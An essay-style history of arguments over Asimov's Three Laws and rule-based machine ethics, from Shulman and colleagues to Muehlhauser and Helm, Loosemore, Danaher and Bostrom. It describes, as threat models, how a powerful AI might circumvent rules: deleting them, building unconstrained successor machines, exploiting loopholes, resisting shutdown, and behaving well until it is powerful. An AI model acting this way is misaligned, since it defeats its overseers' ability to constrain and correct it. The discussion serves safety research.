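Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton wrote that researchers "agree that any AMAs [artificial moral agents] would be implicit ethical agents", which carry out their purpose safely but cannot necessarily extend moral reasoning to new situations. This claim is hard to accept as it stands. They said opinions differed on whether anyone could or should build "full" ethical agents, which make moral judgements and justify them as people do.

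These terms come from James Moor, who placed a third type, the explicit agent, between the two. An implicit agent behaves well because its designer built good behaviour into it. An explicit agent represents general principles and works out what to do from them. A full agent can judge a wide range of situations as a person would. The fellows left out the explicit agent, which many machine ethicists were trying to build. In the *AI Magazine* article, Anderson and Anderson wrote that most people in the field would call an explicit ethical agent their ultimate goal. One reason they gave was that principles let a machine find the right action in situations its programmers had not foreseen, which the fellows said an implicit agent might be unable to do.

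Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton supported the claim about agreement only by citing Weng and colleagues, who were writing about the safety of household robots, not the aims of machine ethics. A more generous reading of the claim is that every artificial moral agent would be at least an implicit one, which the Andersons could have accepted.

The fellows were wrong about what the Andersons wanted, but this weakens their argument less than it might seem to, because Moor and Drescher drew different distinctions. Moor asked whether a machine represents moral principles, and Drescher asked whether it chooses by outcomes. A program that looks up "never lie" and cites it when questioned is explicit by Moor's test but still follows a rule. MedEthEx could state the principle behind its advice, but it chose between two actions in one kind of case, using scores that people had supplied, so the fellows were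 closer to right about the machines that existed.

Machine ethicists had also considered whether a machine would stay good. Anderson and Anderson discussed the fear that a machine might behave ethically at first and later put its own interests first. Following the philosopher Eric Dietrich, they answered, much as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that humans may have evolved to behave this way and a machine need not. Their answer addresses selfishness, but not the possibility that a machine's goals were slightly wrong from the start.

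### Choosing a theory for the machine

A choice machine needs a way to value outcomes, and consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge actions by their consequences, is an obvious candidate. Utilitarianism is its best-known member. In *Which consequentialism?*, their other paper for the Tokyo conference, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) asked which version a machine should use. Wallach, Allen and Smit had already called the variety of these theories a serious challenge. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton developed the point by sorting the versions that philosophers had proposed, and found many "free variables", settings that a theory leaves open and on which people's intuitions conflict. On LessWrong, a website for discussing rationality and AI, the entry *Moral divergence* uses that term for this disagreement among scholars.

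A utilitarian procedure from the Andersons' article helps show what a free variable is, although they preferred Ross's duties to utilitarianism. For each person affected by an action, the machine multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, by its length in days and by its probability. It adds up everyone's results and chooses the action with the highest total.

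The arithmetic depends on choices that a programmer could have made differently. Suppose a machine can bring about either a day on which ten people exist and enjoy themselves at level 2, or a day on which thirty people exist and enjoy themselves at level 1. The totals are 20 and 30, so the procedure picks the thirty. A machine that maximised the average would pick the ten. The programmer must also find a way to compare one person's level 2 with another's, and decide whether animals and software count. If a program could feel pleasure and the machine counted each copy as a person, a million copies enjoying themselves at level 1 for a day would add a million points. A powerful machine would then have a strong reason to fill every available computer with copies of the program.

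Shulman and colleagues then compared human-level machines built to carry out a particular moral theory with people who profess the same principles. The comparison is useful because people rarely live by a theory alone. A utilitarian philosopher also loves her children and feels horror at cruelty. If her theory required something monstrous, she would probably begin to doubt it, while a machine that had only the theory would have nothing to make it hesitate.

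The two papers together leave the designer in a difficult position. Rules are too rigid for a very capable machine, so it should choose by outcomes, but philosophers have not settled how to value outcomes, and a superintelligent machine might act on a wrong answer before anyone could correct it. The fellows concluded that machine ethicists would need moral psychology, the study of how people actually make moral judgements. Asking people for their values would not be enough because, as the fellows noted in the superintelligence paper, people have no direct insight into what causes their moral intuitions. Many people would divert a train to save lives but refuse to push a man in front of one, and cannot explain why. Psychologists might find the cause, but they could not tell a programmer whether the machine ought to share the intuition or whether it is a prejudice that people would be better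 off without.

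## Muehlhauser and Helm on why rules would not bind a superintelligent machine, 2012

The three fellows had treated the failure of Asimov's Laws as common knowledge. In March 2011 a LessWrong member went looking for the argument behind it. The member knew that many people expected failsafe rules like the Three Laws to make an AI friendly, and assumed that either Yudkowsky, in one of his main articles, or the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), had rebutted this. After skimming these works without finding a rebuttal, the member posted *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* to ask other readers for the arguments. Another member had recently put a similar question to Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president. Vassar recommended *Creating Friendly AI*, but the answer did not seem to be there either, although Yudkowsky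 had argued in it that one restraint on a machine leads to another. A reader could easily miss this in more than two hundred pages.

Muehlhauser and Helm, who both worked with the Institute, argued explicitly in 2012 that rules would not bind a superintelligent machine. The argument takes up about a page of their chapter, and parts of it closely resemble the answers on LessWrong.

### Ten thousand paperclips a day

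The main answer in the thread described a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible but which has a built-in rule against making more than 10,000 a day. The rule does not change that goal. The machine could delete the rule, build other machines that lack it, make giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasted a fraction of a second. A programmer who blocked all four tricks would still have to think of every other trick and every way around the blocks. The poster concluded that it is better to build an AI that does not want to break the rule.

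When somebody asked how a rule differs from a machine's goal, a poster described two businessmen in a country that takes half of everyone's earnings in tax. One wants only money, so he pays what he legally owes and moves the rest into tax shelters. The other wants to make money but also likes paying tax because it helps his country, so he never looks for a shelter. Another poster gave the example of a program that searches for the best plan. The program discards plans that miss its target, but it does not discard a plan for getting around a constraint, and it will choose that plan if it comes closer to the target.

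Where the programmer puts the limit matters a great deal. In an invented example, the machine scores one point for each paperclip. The programmer could cap production at 10,000 a day with a separate rule, or make the score itself stop rising at that number.

| Plan for the day | Score with a separate rule | Score with the limit in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Make 10,000 paperclips and stop | 10,000 | 10,000 |
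| Make 10,000 giant paperclips that each break into 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Also build a second machine, without the rule, that makes a million | 1,010,000 | 10,000 |

If the limit is part of the goal, the machine gains nothing by getting around it. One participant suggested a design of this kind and doubted that the machine would try to circumvent anything, though it might still wipe out all life to protect its future production. Another pointed out that the machine could still raise its expected score by checking its count. If it is 99.9% sure that it has earned the full 10,000 points and would otherwise get none, its expected score is 9,990. More cameras and a recount might make it 99.99% sure and raise the score to 9,999. The gain is only nine points, but the goal doesn't account for the steel and electricity used to get them. The programmer therefore needs a second limit, on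 the resources used to check the first, and then a third.

One member of the thread disagreed that safeguards were hopeless and suggested putting them into the utility function, the formula by which a machine scores outcomes. The machine might flag any plan with an implausibly high score and ask people about it, or score higher for letting people help design its successors. The member also answered the objection that perfect safeguards would be no easier to build than a friendly AI. Nobody had ever proved such a complex program correct, the member said, so a friendly AI could not be perfect either, and it was more useful to ask how much a safeguard changed the probability of disaster. If there were a 10% chance that a machine's goals were dangerously wrong, and a safeguard caught half of such cases, the risk would fall to 5%. The safeguard would then be well worth having, unless it made people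 careless, as another poster feared.

One writer agreed that a few simple laws were inadequate and proposed adding more through "Asimov's Laws++", a single database of legislation and case law that every AI would have to consult before acting. Others replied that lawyers constantly find loopholes, and that a very capable machine could influence the legislature. One critic imagined a machine applying the law on negligence, which can punish people who let someone die. Since everyone who is born dies, the machine might sterilise the whole population to prevent further deaths. No court would read the law this way, because judges understand its purpose.

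### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm thought the word "intelligence" misleads people, who associate it with honesty and modesty. They meant only the ability to achieve goals in many environments, so they wrote of a "machine superoptimizer" instead. If such a machine's goal is to make paperclips, it will be extremely good at making them, but that is no reason to expect it ever to decide it has made enough or to be moved by a moral argument.

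Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated the danger with a story in which an unstoppably powerful genie appears and announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have nothing ready that covers every situation, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it. No one will be able to correct it afterwards.

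They called it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. It has two properties that make it dangerous:

- Superpower: it can reshape the world in ways people do not expect, so it will find extremely efficient methods of reaching its goals.
- Literalness: it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, so it may act against what people consider common sense.

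Power and literalness would each be much less worrying alone. A weak golem that took its instructions literally could do little damage. A powerful genie that understood and respected the purpose of its instructions would be useful to anyone with decent wishes. Yudkowsky complained in 2001 that people worried too much about golems, but Muehlhauser and Helm used one as their model of the whole problem.

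Muehlhauser and Helm then considered what the machine might do if it were given various moral theories to follow. A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each endlessly repeating the most pleasant experience possible. Defining pleasure in terms of the human brain would not help much, because neuroscientists had found that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation, and a machine could add this gloss to the sensation of lying still on the ground. A machine told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One told to satisfy human desires would face the problem that people's desires are inconsistent and that two people often want the same prize, so it might do better by rewiring everyone to want something easy to provide.

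When Muehlhauser asked LessWrong for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, one reader called the genie analogy forced, because anyone who understands the idea of a superoptimizer does not need it. Another pointed out that the genie hardly appears again after its introduction. The story does, however, make it easy to see the assumption that people get only one attempt. The examples lose much of their force if people can watch the machine begin to rewire someone and then switch it off.

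Commenters also raised a real case of literalness. In the early 1980s, EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval war game. It won with strategies that human players thought contrary to the spirit of the game, such as sinking its own damaged ships. One reader concluded that "the AI optimizes for what you tell it to optimize for". The case supports the claim about literalness, but because EURISKO had very little power, it does not show that a stronger machine would be as literal.

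### Four faults that any machine's rules can have

Some machine ethicists had proposed machines that obey rules. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that the problems with this were as old as Asimov's stories. Rules can conflict, as when a machine must answer truthfully and also keep a patient's secrets. They can also leave gaps, so a machine with rules against killing and lying may still buy up a town's whole water supply. Even a single rule can be impossible to obey if every available action harms someone.

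The remaining, less familiar fault is that a rule may be consistent and cover every case but still lead to trouble when somebody applies it several times in a row. Muehlhauser and Helm cited the philosopher Philip Pettit's *Akrasia, Collective and Individual* (2003), which is about groups that settle one question after another. A journal's three editors, the kind of group Pettit had in mind, might always do what the majority wants. In January they vote on whether to freeze the subscription price, in June on whether to publish whatever outside reviewers approve, and in December on whether to accept technical papers, which are expensive to print, on the same terms as others. The journal can afford any two of these policies, but if it adopts all three, the reviewers may approve more technical papers than the frozen price can pay for.

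| | Freeze the price? | Publish what reviewers approve? | Accept technical papers on equal terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First editor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second editor | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third editor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each editor supports two policies that the journal can afford together. But each of the three policies has majority support, so if the editors follow majority rule, they commit the journal to all three, which it cannot do. A household robot that obeyed the majority of the family on every question could also end up committed to something it cannot do.

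The robot could check each new decision against the earlier ones, but it would then sometimes have to overrule the majority. The result would also depend on the order of the questions. If the editors vote in the order given, they have to give up the equal treatment of technical papers, but if they vote on the technical papers first and the reviewers last, they have to give up the reviewers instead.

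These faults affect weak machines as well as strong ones, and designers can often tolerate them. A hospital can rank its staff, for example, and a journal can hold a special meeting. Muehlhauser and Helm needed a further argument to show that rules are especially unreliable for a machine far more capable than the people who wrote them.

### Outside the goals or inside them

A programmer can put a rule outside a superintelligent machine's goals, as a check on what it may do, or inside them, as part of what it is trying to achieve. Muehlhauser and Helm thought neither was likely to work.

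If the rule is outside the machine's goals, the machine will recognise it as an obstacle to them and do everything in its power to remove or circumvent it. It could delete the source code that contains the rule or create new machines without it, two of the tricks from the LessWrong thread. It could also follow the rule's wording while defeating its intention, as a lawyer does with a loophole, but with far worse results. To prevent this, people would have to out-think a machine much better at thinking than they are.

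For this step they relied on Omohundro. He argued that a system which chooses actions by how well they serve its goals will tend to try to stay in operation, gain resources and keep its goals unchanged, unless its designers take special care. Almost any goal is easier to achieve that way. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, which would resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a fear of death, because it can't win games while it is off. A rule that stops the robot from winning is the same kind of obstacle as the off switch. On this account the machine does not resent the rule, so the argument avoids the mistake that Yudkowsky had found in talk of robot rebellion.

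But the premise limits the argument to machines that plan towards open-ended goals, understand their own programs and can change them or build another machine. It does not cover a cash dispenser with a daily withdrawal limit, which has no ability to search for ways around that limit. Muehlhauser and Helm accepted a limit of this sort in a note, explaining that they meant a future machine whose goals concern the state of the world, not the learning systems of their own day.

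Asimov's robots may not have rules separate from their goals. A LessWrong poster thought the First Law was the robot's basic drive, not a failsafe. "Runaround" supports this, since Speedy's brain weighs the Laws against each other as if they were goals, and he has no other purpose that they obstruct. The argument about obstacles therefore applies best to a machine that an engineer builds for some other purpose, such as making money, and then adds the Laws to. The other half of the dilemma applies to robots like Speedy.

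A machine has no reason to remove a rule that is part of its goals, but the programmer must then define the rule's words. Muehlhauser and Helm gave the example "do not harm humans" and said that both "harm" and "humans" are ambiguous. If "harm" means pain in the brain, the rule leads to the same sort of problem as telling the machine to maximise pleasure. The other two definitions in the table come from similar cases in the chapter and the LessWrong thread.

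| What "harm" means in the program | What the machine may do without harming anybody |
|---|---|
| Pain signals in the brain | Keep everyone under anaesthetic |
| Death | Freeze everyone alive, so that they cannot interfere |
| Failing to get what one wants | Rewire people to want very little |

The programmer could also forbid each of these. In the thread, a poster imagined a list of ten thousand such prohibitions and asked what the ancient Romans would have left out of theirs. They would not have known to forbid cancer-causing radiation or thought to forbid slavery. Some prohibitions also need exceptions, since it is usually wrong to disable somebody but right to disable a gunman about to start a massacre. A list that covered all this would have to contain all of human values.

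A vague definition of "harm" can be good enough for people or a hospital robot but disastrous for a superintelligence, because a superintelligence considers far more plans. Suppose that one plan in a million satisfies the definition while doing something terrible, and that such plans tend to score highly because they ignore what people care about. A machine that compares ten plans will almost never find one, but a machine that compares a hundred million will find about a hundred and probably choose one of them.

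This half of the dilemma is still the weaker one. *Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a superintelligence is not omnipotent, so constraints in its goals do not have to be perfect, only strong enough to make taking over the world too difficult. Many of the steps in a takeover have nothing to do with the machine's real task, so forbidding them need not make it useless. A machine that designs vaccines, for example, has no need to control an army. Muehlhauser and Helm claimed only that rules are "unlikely to seriously constrain" such a machine, which allows that they might. How likely that is depends on how powerful the machine is, which neither side could measure.

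Muehlhauser and Helm also did not think that a machine could safely learn the meaning of "harm" from examples. They repeated a story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks among trees. The network did well even on photographs it had not been trained on, but it failed on a fresh set from the same forest. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The story may be apocryphal, but engineers do encounter this fault. A machine trained in ethics could pick up the wrong pattern in the same way, and it would also create situations unlike any in its examples.

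### What people would want if they knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that programmers cannot state what people want because people do not know it themselves. In one experiment they described, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Most of these men did not notice the switch and readily gave reasons for choosing the woman they had rejected, such as liking her smile.

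Muehlhauser and Helm looked for a solution in the desires people have about their own desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and a sociopath who reads about altruism wishes he cared about others. They suggested that a machine should perhaps aim at the values people would have if they were better informed and had more of the desires they want to have. Such a machine might help Mary stop wanting cake instead of baking her one.

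Philosophers call these "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value. Yudkowsky had proposed one for machines in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. He described it poetically as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. The machine would work out which of these improved wishes everybody shares and act on them. Unlike a fixed list of rules, this allows for moral progress. A machine that followed what the Romans would have wanted on reflection might have abolished slavery. Reflection might also remove some disagreements. If one man wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their wishes may come closer together.

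As a first step, Muehlhauser and Helm suggested studying the brain. Neuroscientists had found evidence that it has several separate systems for assigning value. One plans by predicting results, while an older one repeats whatever worked before. People's choices may look inconsistent because the older system sometimes overrides the planning system. If so, researchers might be able to infer a consistent set of values from the planning system alone. They would have to assume that people would prefer the planning system's values if they understood the difference.

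Muehlhauser and Helm listed open questions about extrapolating human values: whose values to use, which procedure to follow, and how far different people's values would converge. The calculation might be too large for any computer, and running it might cause unacceptable harm. Researchers would still have to put the result into a machine and make sure it survived the machine's self-improvement. They also asked whether the process leads to a single result. A woman who reads one philosopher at twenty and another at forty may reach different convictions than if she had read them in the opposite order, and "what she would want if she knew more" leaves open which order counts.

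This proposal also has to be built into the machine's goals, so it faces the same half of the dilemma as "do not harm humans". The programmer no longer has to define "harm" but must define "knew more" and "the people we wished we were". That could be an improvement, because the machine can keep looking for the answer after the programmer has finished. But Muehlhauser and Helm did not show that these phrases are easier to define, and a reader of the draft complained that they said very little about what solutions would look like.

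### A machine that knows better

The most persistent critic of this kind of argument was Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State. He accepted that machines could become extremely intelligent, and he and Ben Goertzel wrote "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable", a chapter in the same collection as Muehlhauser and Helm's. But he rejected the idea, first in a 2012 essay, that such a machine would follow its instructions foolishly.

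Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip: Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* attacks two versions of a story, one from the psychologist Gary Marcus and one from a list of questions and answers by Muehlhauser. In the story, a benevolent "Nanny AI" is told to make people happy and forces everyone onto a dopamine drip. The machine is supposed to understand the world better than any human, so it knows what people mean by happiness, that they are begging it to stop, and that its makers never intended a drip. Yet it must treat one crude definition in its program as beyond question. Loosemore called this whole class of scenarios "logically incoherent". He expected such a machine to detect the fault in itself. He argued that a machine that could ignore so much evidence on one subject would probably do so on others too, and would never become clever enough to be dangerous.

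Rob Bensinger replied on LessWrong in 2013 that a genie can grant a wish badly without being malicious, weak or stupid. It may know exactly what the wisher meant and not care. A machine will use its understanding of people's intentions to pursue whatever goals it has, just as a swindler uses his understanding of what his victim wants. If the machine's goal is to raise dopamine, knowing that people hate being put on a drip will only help it predict that they will resist.

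Bensinger also argued that the order of events makes the problem harder. Programmers must give a machine its goals while it is still simple enough for them to change, but at that stage it cannot understand what they mean. By the time it understands, it may be too powerful to change and unwilling to let them try. A superintelligence could tell its makers how to build a safe machine, but they could trust its advice only if they had already made it safe.

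Bensinger was right that understanding what people want does not make a machine care about it. Loosemore's argument would succeed if the machine's goal were to do what its makers meant, because it would then have a reason to check its definition of happiness against everything it knew. But someone would have to give it that goal, and Muehlhauser and Helm were asking how. Loosemore had a point about the storytellers, who assumed without much argument that an advanced machine would keep a fixed definition at the centre of its goals while the rest of its knowledge improved. Bensinger's point about timing looks weaker now, because language models can work out what people mean by ordinary requests while their makers can still retrain them. This gives programmers an opportunity he did not expect, but it does not guarantee that the models will care.

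### How much an example can prove

*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, includes the chapter under its earlier title, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", with a commentary of at most two pages by the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú. The legal philosopher John Danaher examined the argument at much greater length in two posts on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He restated it in numbered premises, partly because he thought a clever thought experiment can encourage careless reasoning.

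As Danaher reconstructed it, the case against stating values or rules in advance has two premises. The first is that if the best available moral theory has disastrous results when followed strictly, a superintelligent machine will probably bring those results about. The second is that every available theory has such results. The first premise depends on the machine being both literal and extremely powerful, and Danaher did not feel able to judge whether real programs are literal in this way. He mentioned the critic Alexander Kruel's suggestion that writers on AI risk overlook how people develop software. Engineers would stop developing a program if they saw it follow its rules in absurd ways. This reply works if the absurd behaviour appears while the machine is still weak, but not if the machine behaves well until it has enough power to do something new, as Shulman and his colleagues had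 feared.

Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that nobody can prove the second premise, because nobody can test every theory, including those that philosophers have not yet thought of. They named more than a dozen theories they had not examined, including the Andersons' version of Ross's duties, and invited readers to test these on the superoptimizer.

Danaher was also unimpressed by the problem of a rule that a machine would break whatever it did. He argued that in a true moral dilemma no choice is better than another, so it does not matter which one the machine makes. At worst, it would be unable to decide. That is a fair answer when two options are equally good. But a bare ban on harming anyone also forbids both options when one would kill five people and the other would bruise somebody's arm, and in that case the choice matters.

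Danaher's main question was about the standard of proof. Philosophers usually reject a theory if it gives the wrong answer in any possible case. Danaher thought that people who warn of an AI disaster had adopted the same standard, and would not call a machine safe until they had ruled out disaster in every physically possible world. Engineers never demand this of a bridge. The one argument he saw for this standard was that a sufficiently powerful machine might eventually be able to bring about any physically possible world. On that view, an example such as the universe full of tiny happy minds has practical as well as philosophical importance. Danaher left the question open, and the answer depends on superpower, the property he had chosen not to challenge.

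### Bostrom's textbook case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a much larger readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the ways of controlling such a machine into those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it wants. The simplest of the second kind is "direct specification", in which programmers write down the rules or values. His standard example of the rule-based version is Asimov's Three Laws. He thought it embarrassing for the human species that they had remained the state of the art for more than half a century, especially since Asimov had probably designed them to fail in interesting ways.

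Bostrom then tried to make the First Law precise. If it means that the robot must minimize the probability of harm to any human, the other two Laws never take effect, because some action will always lower that probability very slightly. A robot whose owner tells it to fetch a chair should check the smoke alarm or the stairs instead. He also asked whether the Law lets a robot stop a sadist from tormenting his victim, if the sadist counts as harmed by the interruption. He wondered how to compare physical pain with social injustice, and why the Law ignores animals and digital minds.

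Bostrom considered a legal system the closest thing people have to a set of rules for a superintelligence acting freely in the world, much as "Asimov's Laws++" had. But legal systems developed through long trial and error, and people can amend them. Judges and juries also use common sense to set aside readings that the legislators obviously did not intend. The rules for a superintelligence would have to be right the first time. Bostrom thought it more promising to specify a process by which the machine could work out the right values for itself. His main example was coherent extrapolated volition.

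## Which faults each group stressed, and where they disagreed

Machine ethicists and Friendly AI writers had been criticising the Three Laws for more than a decade by the time Bostrom made them his standard example of rules that fail. They agreed that the Laws were inadequate but gave different reasons, which come down to six faults. Five of these, including gaps (situations that no rule covers), concern whether the Laws would work. The sixth is injustice to the robot.

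The table lists a fault as "central" if the writers' case against the Laws, or against similar rules, depends on it, and as "mentioned" if they raise it only in passing.

| Fault | Singularity Institute, 2001–2004 | Anderson, 2005–2011 | Wallach and Allen, 2008–2009 | Shulman and colleagues, 2009 | Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Central |
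| Rule conflict | Absent | Absent | Central | Absent | Mentioned |
| Gaps | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned |
| Literal interpretation | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Central |
| Circumvention | Central | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| Injustice to the robot | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are debatable. Wallach and Allen's question about the surgeon could count as literal interpretation, because a robot that stopped every cut would follow the First Law's wording but defeat its purpose. The marks for Shulman and colleagues are based on what they wrote about rules in general, since they gave the Laws only half a sentence.

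Anderson focused almost entirely on one criticism of the Three Laws. She also discusses conflicts between duties in her 2005 paper, but as the main difficulty for the alternative she took from Ross.

G. Worley had called the Laws unjust before she did, in "Robot Oppression: Unethicality of the Three Laws", an essay on the Singularity Institute's campaign website in 2004. The charge never became important to the Friendly AI writers. Yudkowsky disliked a "slave mentality" mainly because he thought it would break down. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that their machine need not even be sentient, and it is hard to see how a rule could wrong a machine that cannot feel anything.

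### One order in a care home

To see how these views differ, suppose the manager of a care home tells its robot to keep everyone in the building from harm. None of these writers discussed such a case, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

Wallach and Allen would expect trouble on the first evening. Two residents might fall at once on different floors, and the robot couldn't work out from the order which of them to help. A nurse might approach a third resident with a needle, and the robot would have to recognize the injection as treatment. Wallach and Allen would still keep rules, because a care home is a fairly limited setting. The manager could replace the order with narrower ones, such as calling the nearest nurse whenever somebody falls. The robot would do less than the manager first asked, but people could rely on it.

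Anderson would object to how people could treat the robot, even if no resident ever came to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey everyone, so a bored visitor could order it to pull off its own arm. The robot would have no grounds to refuse, because the order harms nobody in the building. Anderson would think this wrong if the robot were like Andrew in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man". If it were not, she would still worry that the visitor might go on to treat people badly.

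Yudkowsky would have said in 2001 that the manager should start by making sure the machine cared about the residents, since it would then protect them without being ordered to. Otherwise, programmers would have to keep adding restraints to protect the first restraint.

Shulman and colleagues would ask what happens when a robot's abilities change. Suppose a care-home robot is ordered to protect residents from falls. While it can only carry trays and call for help, it obeys by calling for help. Once an engineer connects it to the door locks, it locks residents in their bedrooms, because most falls happen on the stairs. A year of tests without access to the locks would not have revealed this behavior.

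Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a machine capable enough to find whatever plan best fits the wording of its orders. Suppose residents suffer forty injuries a year inside the building. Better handrails would reduce this to thirty, locking the bedrooms to five, and moving everyone out to zero. The manager could change the order to cover the residents wherever they are, but the robot might then sedate them.

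That assumes the order is the robot's goal. If its goal were to cut the home's costs, and the order were a separate check, it might hand the work to a second machine that hadn't been given the order.

These predictions are compatible because they concern different robots. Wallach and Allen's robot is a modest extension of the machines of 2008, while nobody had built anything like the robot that empties the building. The remedies differ more than the predictions do. Narrower rules solve most of Wallach and Allen's problem, but they would not stop the visitor from ordering the robot to damage itself. A machine that searched hard enough for loopholes would probably find some in the narrower rules too.

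### Whether the machine should be subordinate

Anderson argues that the Laws are unjust, Wallach and Allen that they are too crude outside narrow settings, and the Friendly AI writers that any such rule fails once the machine is powerful enough. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. A hospital's rules for its robots could satisfy Wallach and Allen and still enslave a robot like Andrew. A law giving robots full rights would free Andrew but would not restrain a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

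The first and third claims can also conflict. Anderson and the Friendly AI writers both wanted something better than a machine constrained by orders, but they disagreed about what it should be. Anderson would weigh the interests of a machine with moral standing alongside everyone else's, and sometimes the machine's interests should prevail. Shulman and colleagues wanted a very powerful machine to prefer the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake. Such a machine would not need orders, but it would be more completely devoted to people than Andrew was, because Andrew obeyed while wanting something else.

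The two groups' views can conflict sharply, as in the case of the judge who freed Andrew because Andrew understood freedom and wanted it. Anderson expected sceptics to say that somebody had merely programmed a real robot to ask for freedom. On Omohundro's argument, however, a machine built to make paperclips would also want freedom, because interference would reduce the number of paperclips it could make. It could truthfully say so and would understand what it was asking for, so the judge's test would free the machine that the Friendly AI writers feared most.

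Anderson could answer that a right to freedom doesn't include a right to harm others. Courts free people and lock some of them up again when they turn out to be dangerous, which works because the police can overpower a released prisoner. If a machine could grow beyond anyone's control, the court would have to be sure it was safe before freeing it, and until then would be holding a being that might have done nothing wrong.

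The same difficulty affects how people would build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's wisdom tournaments, with half the AI's mind shut down and false information in its memory, are a sensible way to test a program, but they would be a terrible thing to do to one that had the moral standing of a person. The Friendly AI writers' case for control is strongest early on, before anyone knows whether the machine is safe, but at that stage nobody would know whether it had moral standing either.

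The conflict arises only for a machine that has moral standing and could become dangerous. The robots Wallach and Allen had in mind met neither condition. Anderson also accepted a good deal of subordination for machines without standing. She read Kant as allowing people to make such machines serve human ends, as long as people did not mistreat them.

### Is a strict machine a good one?

Anderson agreed with Muehlhauser and Helm that a machine would follow its principles more strictly than people do. She considered this one of the best reasons for building ethical machines, because people drop their principles when they get carried away by emotion, whereas a machine could apply a consistent set every time. Muehlhauser and Helm feared the same strictness in the Golem Genie of their thought experiment.

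Following a principle strictly is an advantage only if the principle is right, and is dangerous otherwise. Anderson could welcome strictness because she expected people to keep amending the principles and to add new duties when experts judged a case differently. Muehlhauser and Helm assumed that people would have no chance to make such changes.

The two groups also disagreed about how much a machine's principles have to cover. Anderson thought a machine's ethics could not be more complete than the ethical theory people already accept, and that designers should leave grey areas where experts still disagree. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined a genie that would adopt the first coherent theory it heard, without waiting for the experts.

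They disagree less than it seems, because Anderson was mainly defending a machine that advises people and can leave hard questions to them. She saw that a machine acting alone would either be unable to act when it faced such a question or have to decide arbitrarily, and she found both unsatisfactory.

Either side could cite Andrew's argument that the Third Law lets him die. Anderson took such inventive readings as a sign of moral agency. An engineer who had installed the Law to stop robots from destroying themselves would call the same reasoning a loophole. Andrew's reading is easy to admire because it harms nobody else, but a robot could use the same skill to look for a way round the First Law.

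These differences stem from a disagreement about whether a more rational machine is likely to behave better. Anderson thought that people's irrational fears explained much of their bad behaviour towards Andrew, and hoped that intelligent machines could show people how to act more ethically. Muehlhauser and Helm criticised a similar hope held by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They replied that this pattern may depend on how human minds and societies work, so it can't be used to predict how a machine would behave. They also saw common sense as a set of complex human abilities that a designed mind may lack.

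That reply also applies to Anderson, since removing fear and prejudice from a machine would not give it any concern for people. But she did not rely on intelligence alone, because she wanted the machine to learn from judgements supplied by ethicists.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cited evidence against trusting such judgements. In some experiments, people's moral judgements shifted with irrelevant things, such as the smell of fresh bread or a bad smell too faint to notice. Other research suggested that people who reason from moral rules are often justifying an emotional reaction they have already had. If ethicists are like other people, a program that learns from them will learn some of these distortions. Later attempts to repeat experiments of this kind have had mixed results, so the evidence is weaker than it looked in 2012. Anderson also planned to start from cases where the answer is clear,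 and irrelevant influences such as smells are unlikely to change people's judgements about those.

### Who believed in the Laws?

Both groups presented themselves as correcting a popular mistake, that of taking Asimov's Laws seriously as a way of guiding future AI. Anderson thought that people often made this mistake, and Emerson wrote in announcing the 2004 campaign that the Laws "are often taken seriously" for this purpose. Neither named anyone who held this view. The complaint continued after the period. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, an episode of a podcast on human–robot interaction, Bartneck (2021) called the Laws "seductively simple" and reported that journalists and policymakers still frequently reply that Asimov solved the problem.

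Some people did defend the Laws, as Finlayson did on a mailing list in 1999. But a belief among journalists and film-goers is different from a position in a field of research. Muehlhauser and Helm named two machine ethicists who had proposed rule-following machines, and one of them, Powers, wanted his machine to follow Kant rather than Asimov's Laws.

Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, asked experts about the Laws around 2006. He was more sympathetic to the Laws than most of their critics were. He had read in Asimov's essays that Asimov fully expected engineers to build the Laws into future robots. Asimov saw them as an explicit version of the safety measures in any tool, and McCauley wondered whether he had a point.

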